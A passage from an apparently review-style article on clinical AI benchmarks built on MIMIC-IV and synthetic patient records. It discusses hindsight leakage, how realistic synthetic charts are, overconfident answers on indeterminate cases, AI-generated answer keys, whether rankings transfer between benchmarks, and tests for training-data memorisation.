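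Any cut-off also depends on precise times. Ahmed and colleagues found that rounding MIMIC-IV's timestamps to the nearest week made it impossible to tell which of two diagnoses came first in 83.3% of the sequences they checked. Blurring dates more heavily to protect patients would therefore make it harder to keep later information out of a test.

One remedy for simulators is to give them only what staff knew on arrival. The simulated results then become less informative, and prompted simulators already lose most of the signal. The results may also contradict the patient's real disease, because the simulator no longer has that information. Replaying recorded results wherever they exist would limit both problems. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the retention figure next to the scores.

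None of these remedies can separate hindsight from ordinary patient history. To do that, test builders would need the notes that emergency doctors wrote before they knew the diagnosis. Beth Israel Deaconess could release those notes if it still has them, but it would first have to mask another large body of free text, and the masking would miss some names and leave some patients' stories recognisable.

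## How well test patients resemble real ones, and whether scores carry over

A set of test patients can be realistic in three senses. Each chart can look like one a hospital might have produced, the whole set can match the people hospitals treat, or a model's score on the set can predict how well the model would do in care. Realism in one sense is weak evidence of realism in the others. For example, a thousand charts of 67-year-old women with high potassium could each convince a doctor, but together they would be a poor sample of a hospital's patients.

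### Can doctors tell the charts apart?

The most relevant test of how charts look concerns Synthetic Hospital, published in September 2026, whose 1,268 patients come from medical teaching material. Park and colleagues asked ten licensed physicians to label the same ten charts as real or synthetic. Five charts were synthetic and five came from MIMIC-IV, and each synthetic patient matched a real one on age, sex, type of illness and length of chart. The physicians were right in 53 of 100 judgments (95% interval 43% to 63%), while guessing would give about 50. They recognised 52% of the real charts and 54% of the synthetic ones. The best physician got nine out of ten, but if ten people guessed, someone would score that high about one time in ten.

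Park and colleagues' heading for this result, "Synthetic records are indistinguishable from real", is too strong. The interval includes 63%, and doctors who were right that often could tell the charts apart to some extent. The number of charts limits the result more than the number of judgments does. The physicians saw five of the 1,268 synthetic patients. If one chart in ten had a glaring flaw, a random five would include no flawed charts 59% of the time.

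The team also edited the real charts substantially before physicians saw them. MIMIC-IV's notes look so different from Synthetic Hospital's that physicians could have sorted them by layout alone, so a rule-based program restyled the five real patients' charts. It moved their shifted dates to between 2020 and 2024 while keeping the intervals, gave masked doctors invented names, spelled out abbreviated laboratory panels and drug schedules, and cut long radiology reports to their conclusions. It left the clinical prose alone, except to drop clauses whose subject the masking had removed. The team then deleted sections that only one set of charts could have: social history from the synthetic charts, and demographics and the assessment and plan from the real ones.

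These steps were reasonable, but they narrow the result. The physicians never compared the most revealing part of a chart, the assessment and plan, where a doctor writes down what is probably wrong and what to do about it. The study shows that the remaining parts of real and synthetic charts are hard to tell apart in a shared layout, but not whether a synthetic chart could pass beside an untouched MIMIC-IV chart. The one restyled note that the paper prints also still has the word "redacted" in brackets in place of the patient's details, although the program was supposed to repair such gaps. If the physicians saw those markers, they missed an easy clue.

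Park and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't deliberately simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors. A physician judging one chart at a time is unlikely to notice this, since many real charts are tidy. But a model tested on all 1,268 patients would rarely face these problems, which make real charts useful for testing.

Other studies suggest that doctors are poor judges of which records are real. Lai and colleagues had senior physicians review a mix of real records and synthetic ones from Patient-Zero. The physicians judged 75.0% of the real records and 60.7% of the synthetic ones to be written by people, so with equal numbers of each they would have been right about 57% of the time. Lai and colleagues blame flaws in the real records for the 25% that the physicians took for AI's work. In *LusoClin* (2026), a set of synthetic notes in European Portuguese, evaluators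 accepted only 9% of the synthetic notes as real, but they also judged 67% of the notes from a real collection to be synthetic. Two people judged each of 14 real notes, and only two of those notes were accepted as real by both.

If doctors take untidiness as a sign of AI, they can rate generated charts as realistic because they are cleaner than real hospital charts. Tuning a generator until doctors approve could therefore produce worse test material.

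### Which patients the data cover

Synthetic Hospital's mix of diseases follows the examination questions it is based on. Circulatory diseases make up 12.6% of its diagnoses, compared with 1.4% in a set of Synthea patients that Park and colleagues generated for comparison. More than half of Synthea's diagnoses (56.8%) fall in a category for general health circumstances and contact with health services, compared with 9.3% of Synthetic Hospital's. Neither set is a real hospital's caseload, and the team did not compare them with MIMIC-IV. They warn against reading the benchmark's frequencies as estimates of how common diseases are.

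MIMIC-IV's patients are real, but all of them are adults who came to the emergency department or an ICU of one Boston teaching hospital. The database provides little information about children, family doctors' patients, or patients at small hospitals that send their hardest cases elsewhere.

Even the emergency patients are a selected group. EarlyDx, an early-diagnosis benchmark, includes only visits that ended in admission. Li and colleagues found that triage nurses had put 57% of its patients in the two most urgent levels and that 53% had arrived by ambulance. The mix of races and languages reflects the hospital's local area rather than the country's population.

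Li and colleagues broke down four models' scores by age, and all four did worse on older patients. The F1 score of Nemotron, a large open-weight model, fell from 0.492 for patients aged 18 to 40 to 0.346 for those over 75, and that of the small model trained on the benchmark fell from 0.802 to 0.718. These scores come from a subset of cases and are higher than the main results, so the drop matters more than the level. A hospital with many elderly patients should expect lower scores than the main results. Differences between racial groups were small, but the figures for Asian, Hispanic and non-English-speaking patients come from fewer than 150 visits each, so a moderate gap could go undetected.

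The records are also too old to reflect recent changes in care, since the newest admissions are from 2022 and the notes stop in 2019. A model that recommends a treatment doctors have adopted since then may lose marks for disagreeing with the chart. This problem has already affected *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where one of the criteria that AI graders disagreed about most concerned a heart-failure treatment whose role has changed over time.

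### Evidence from outside Beth Israel Deaconess

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark built on another hospital's records. It uses 785,207 records from 100 de-identified patients in Stanford's research data warehouse, with up to five years of history for each. The team sampled the patients from those who had a sodium test in hospital on one morning in November 2023, though that date is presumably shifted, because the warehouse had already moved each patient's times. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks, such as finding a laboratory result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral, which the agent carries out through a FHIR server.

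One task has the agent look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 units of replacement potassium for every 0.1 below it. If the threshold is 3.5 and the patient's level is 3.2, the correct order is 30 units. The instructions include the LOINC code for potassium, so the agent doesn't have to work out which code the server uses. Agents had trouble with that step on MIMIC-IV's FHIR version.

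The Stanford records are also tidier than the hospital's own. Jiang and colleagues kept only six kinds of vital sign and left out clinical notes, diagnoses with any missing value, procedures without a code or description, and drugs ordered "as needed". They filled in missing procedure quantities with 1. Fixed rules check the agent's orders, but the server never carries them out, so the patient's chart stays the same whatever the agent does. A benchmark from a second hospital therefore isn't automatically more realistic than one from MIMIC-IV, because its builders can remove as much of the mess as a generator does.

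Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, completed 69.7% of the tasks. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the results by task type are still useful. Claude succeeded on 85% of lookups and 54% of actions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 53% of lookups and 71% of actions. A hospital choosing a model to use in its ordering system would miss this difference if it looked only at the average.

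None of this shows whether a score on MIMIC-IV carries over to Stanford, because no task is the same in both places. As indirect evidence, Qiao and colleagues found that agents trained on EHR-RobustGym's MIMIC-IV questions also improved on five other EHR benchmarks. This is encouraging, though learning to query a database and check the result probably transfers more easily than learning to diagnose one hospital's patients.

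*Osler* (Balachandran, 2026) describes two openly released models that choose between listed answers to medical questions. In an early version of the smaller model, adding tasks from MIMIC-IV raised its accuracy on such tasks from 55.5% to 79.5%, but left it 4.2 points below its starting model on questions from seven public medical datasets. After several changes to the training method, the larger model kept a 14-point gain on MIMIC-IV tasks but only matched its starting model on the public questions, so the gain didn't measurably carry over. Those questions mostly test general medical knowledge, though, and can't show how the model would do on another hospital's charts.

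A direct test of whether scores carry over would ask the same models the same questions, in the same format, about records from several hospitals. The eICU database covers enough hospitals to allow this for questions about laboratory results and drugs.

### When the chart has no answer

Some questions about a patient can't be answered from the chart, and most benchmarks either avoid them or mark one answer as correct anyway. CliniCARE-Bench, published by Chatrath and colleagues in August 2026, allows four verdicts: yes, no, "indeterminate" for lack of data, and "indeterminate" because the evidence is medically ambiguous. It applies each of 25 kinds of question about past care to 30 MIMIC-IV patients, for a total of 750 cases. Agents search the chart with logged tools and must cite their evidence.

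One question is whether an ICU patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A published rule counts a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the patient's usual level, as an injury. If the 67-year-old went to the ICU with a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL on admission, and the hospital had no earlier value, a level of 1.2 or more after the scan would count.

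| Creatinine within 48 hours of the scan | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1.0, then 1.3 | Yes |
| 1.0, then 1.1 | No |
| 1.0 only | Indeterminate, lack of data |
| Any values, but she is on long-term dialysis | Indeterminate, medically ambiguous |

One high value is enough to answer yes, but answering no takes two normal values, because a single normal result may have missed the peak. Doctors may have skipped the second test for the patient in the third row because she looked well. A benchmark that treated the missing test as a no would usually be right about patients like her, and would reward agents for assuming results that aren't in the chart.

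All sixteen systems tested were too ready to answer. They gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of cases where the right verdict was indeterminate, but wrongly declined to answer in only 7% to 17% of cases where the chart settled the question. In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled to check for infection. Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them treated infection as ruled out. One OpenAI system noted that the work-up was incomplete but still answered "no".

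The three systems that got that case right met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. To account for such cases, the benchmark has a second score that counts a verdict only if the system reached it without a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring an illness from a billing code alone. This lowered every system's score by 4.8 to 14.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, and GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy at 76.1%, fell to 71.3%.

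The answer key comes mostly from AI. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every case using the full rules, and the majority verdict became the reference. The models agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the other 11. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 two-to-one verdicts. If those rates held throughout, clinicians would dispute about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark. Neighbouring systems in the ranking are at most two points apart, so errors on that scale could change the order.

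Clinicians also judged the cases from the three models' reports without searching the charts themselves, so they could easily miss something that all three models had missed. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, helped write the answer key. Chatrath and colleagues correctly point out that its vote made no difference to the unanimous cases, but it could have tipped many of the 183 others. However, two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on only 80% of them, so no answer key for such questions will be much more reliable than that.

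Li and colleagues tested how much disagreement over EarlyDx's answer key affects scores. Four experts reviewed the AI's decisions about which diagnoses the early record supported, and at least three of them agreed with it in 76% of cases. When the key was restricted to diagnoses that at least three experts had confirmed, all five models tested scored higher, with GPT-5.5 rising from 0.375 to 0.430, and their ranking stayed the same.

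### Whether rankings carry over

Scores on synthetic patients can be too high or too low and still be useful if they rank models in the right order. Willems, Butterworth and colleagues came closest to testing this in *Future Querying* (August 2026). They gave models only a patient's earlier reports and asked about the patient's future, such as whether a complication would develop within three days. They used 3,226 synthetic patients, whose reports Gemini 2.5 Flash had written one after another from a hidden profile, and 9,733 MIMIC-IV patients with real discharge summaries and radiology reports.

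The same four models led on both sets, and larger, more expensive models generally did better on each, which suggests that synthetic patients can separate strong models from weak ones. The evidence is weaker for the order within each group, because Willems and colleagues give no rank correlation, and no study seems to have compared full rankings of the same models on synthetic and MIMIC-IV patients. All four leaders scored above 50% on the synthetic patients, but only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 did so on the MIMIC-IV patients, and barely.

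Because of cost, the team ran three models on only 4% of the MIMIC-IV test questions, or about 660, which leaves a margin of error of about four points either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the questions for both sets and graded the answers, so any bias it has could affect both, and their results may agree more than those of independently built sets would. Synthetic reports are also longer, typically about 4,000 characters compared with about 900 in MIMIC-IV, and synthetic patients have at most ten reports, while real patients have up to 341.

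Willems and colleagues also trained small models on each set and saw similar gains of 12 to 20 points on the synthetic patients and 12 to 22 on MIMIC-IV. They report no results for models trained on synthetic patients and tested on real ones, though that test would have taken little extra work.

Models may rank differently on different benchmarks. Synthetic Hospital and EHR-RobustGym both tested versions of Kimi 2.5, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. On Synthetic Hospital's diagnosis task, Kimi came first with 0.73, ahead of Gemini with 0.68 and DeepSeek with 0.66. On EHR-RobustGym's unanswerable questions about MIMIC-IV, Kimi came last with 37.1%, behind Gemini with 58.4% and DeepSeek with 53.5%. The tasks are very different, and three models are too few to prove anything. Kimi 2.5 also wrote the charts in Synthetic Hospital, which may have helped it read them. But the change is what one would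 expect if a model does well on complete charts and badly when something is missing.

Synthetic Hospital's scores for real doctors raise another doubt about whether scores carry over to practice. Seven physicians did some of the tasks on 13 patients. On diagnosis they averaged 0.66, and the best scored 0.89, so the task seems to measure a skill that good doctors have. On summarising a chart they averaged 0.05. The best model scored 0.55, from which Park and colleagues conclude that it misses roughly half of the relevant findings. The score counts how many of up to 20 listed findings appear in the summary, so a doctor who writes three useful sentences will miss most of them. Because practising doctors score almost nothing on this scale, it is unlikely to predict who would write a better summary on a ward.

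The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking on real charts. In EarlyDx, Claude Opus 4.8 lists an average of 5.8 diagnoses per patient, while the answer key has 1.4. Even if its list includes all the right ones, only about a quarter of its answers can count as correct, so its F1 score is low. Li and colleagues also measured the share of right diagnoses that appeared in each model's first five answers, which was 81% for Claude and 54% for the small model they had trained. Claude would better suit a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out, and the small model would better suit a triage screen with room for one line.

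System rankings also vary with the clinical question. Chatrath and colleagues compared every pair of their 16 systems on each of 25 questions. The pair's overall order reversed in 30% of the comparisons, and the two systems tied in 13%. Fourteen systems came first, or tied for first, on at least one question. Much of this variation is chance, because each question had only 30 cases, which gives a system's score a margin of error of about 16 points. A hospital choosing a product for one task would need far more than 30 cases of that task.

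The choice of human or AI grader can affect the top of the ranking. In *KlinikeBench*, the ranking stayed mostly the same when the AI judge changed, but one judge put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first or tied for first under the other judges.

Park and colleagues cite a review of 39 benchmarks in which models scored 84% to 90% on tests of medical knowledge but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. Tests in which agents read charts measure practice, but a retrospective chart is still very different from a ward, where the patient's condition changes and a nurse may know something that nobody has typed. Park, Willems, Chatrath and their colleagues did not run their models in a working hospital. To find out whether a benchmark predicts performance there, a hospital could record several models' answers on new admissions without showing them to staff, score the answers once the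 outcomes were known, and compare the models' ranking with their ranking on the benchmark.

### Whether models have already seen the patients

A model trained on a patient's chart may recall the answer instead of working it out. Some medical models are deliberately trained on MIMIC-IV. About 35% of Osler's 1.53 million training examples, for instance, come from MIMIC-IV admissions before 2014. Balachandran tested the models only on different patients from 2014 onwards, which is good practice and is possible because MIMIC-IV gives real dates in three-year groups. But benchmarks such as MIMIC-CDM don't separate patients by year, so testing Osler on them will probably include some of its training patients.

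Other cases are harder to spot. *The Word and the Way* (2026) describes a training corpus for German medical language models that includes nearly all of MIMIC-IV's published discharge summaries (330,485), translated into German by other models. Searching that corpus for an English sentence from the 67-year-old's summary would find nothing.

Makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to test the models to learn what they were trained on. Li and colleagues cut off 200 MIMIC radiology reports in the middle of the findings and had three models continue them. They compared each continuation with the real second half and, as a control, with a random report from the same collection.

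| Model | Average longest matching run, real text | Same, random report | Exact ten-word-piece matches with the real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (open-weight) | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% |

No model produced an exact ten-piece match with a random report. The longest match for any model was twelve pieces, which is short enough to come from radiologists' stock phrases. Li and colleagues conclude that they can neither establish nor rule out that the commercial models memorised the reports.

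The control makes even this weak signal hard to interpret, because a random report may describe a different kind of scan. A model given the first half of a chest X-ray report will continue in the language of chest X-rays, so its text will match the real second half better than it matches a report on a broken wrist, even if the model has memorized neither report. Reports on the same kind of scan with similar findings would be a fairer comparison.

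Li and colleagues also argue that the main test's results count against memorisation, since the models mostly failed to find diagnoses that the record didn't state, which is where recall would help most. This argument is sensible but incomplete, because the models could have been trained on the radiology reports without the billing codes that served as answers. A model trained on a discharge summary might also recall the general course of the illness without being able to repeat a sentence of it.

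Synthetic patients don't remove the risk that a model saw the test material in training. Synthetic Hospital's charts come from public examination-style questions, which a model may well have seen with their answers. Park and colleagues keep the answers for 268 patients private, which stops models from training on those charts but not on the questions behind them. Balachandran avoids the problem for some of his benchmark's questions by using only trial registrations, drug records and abstracts dated March 2026 or later, but MIMIC-IV's records are too old for this approach.

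MIMIC-IV's makers are better placed than outsiders to check whether a model was trained on its notes. They removed the 15,748 patients in their withheld test set from the public files about two months before the current release of the notes, so those patients' notes have probably never been public, apart from any in MIMIC-III or MIMIC-CXR. If a model continued the published patients' reports more accurately than the withheld patients' reports on similar scans, that would be good evidence that it was trained on the published ones.
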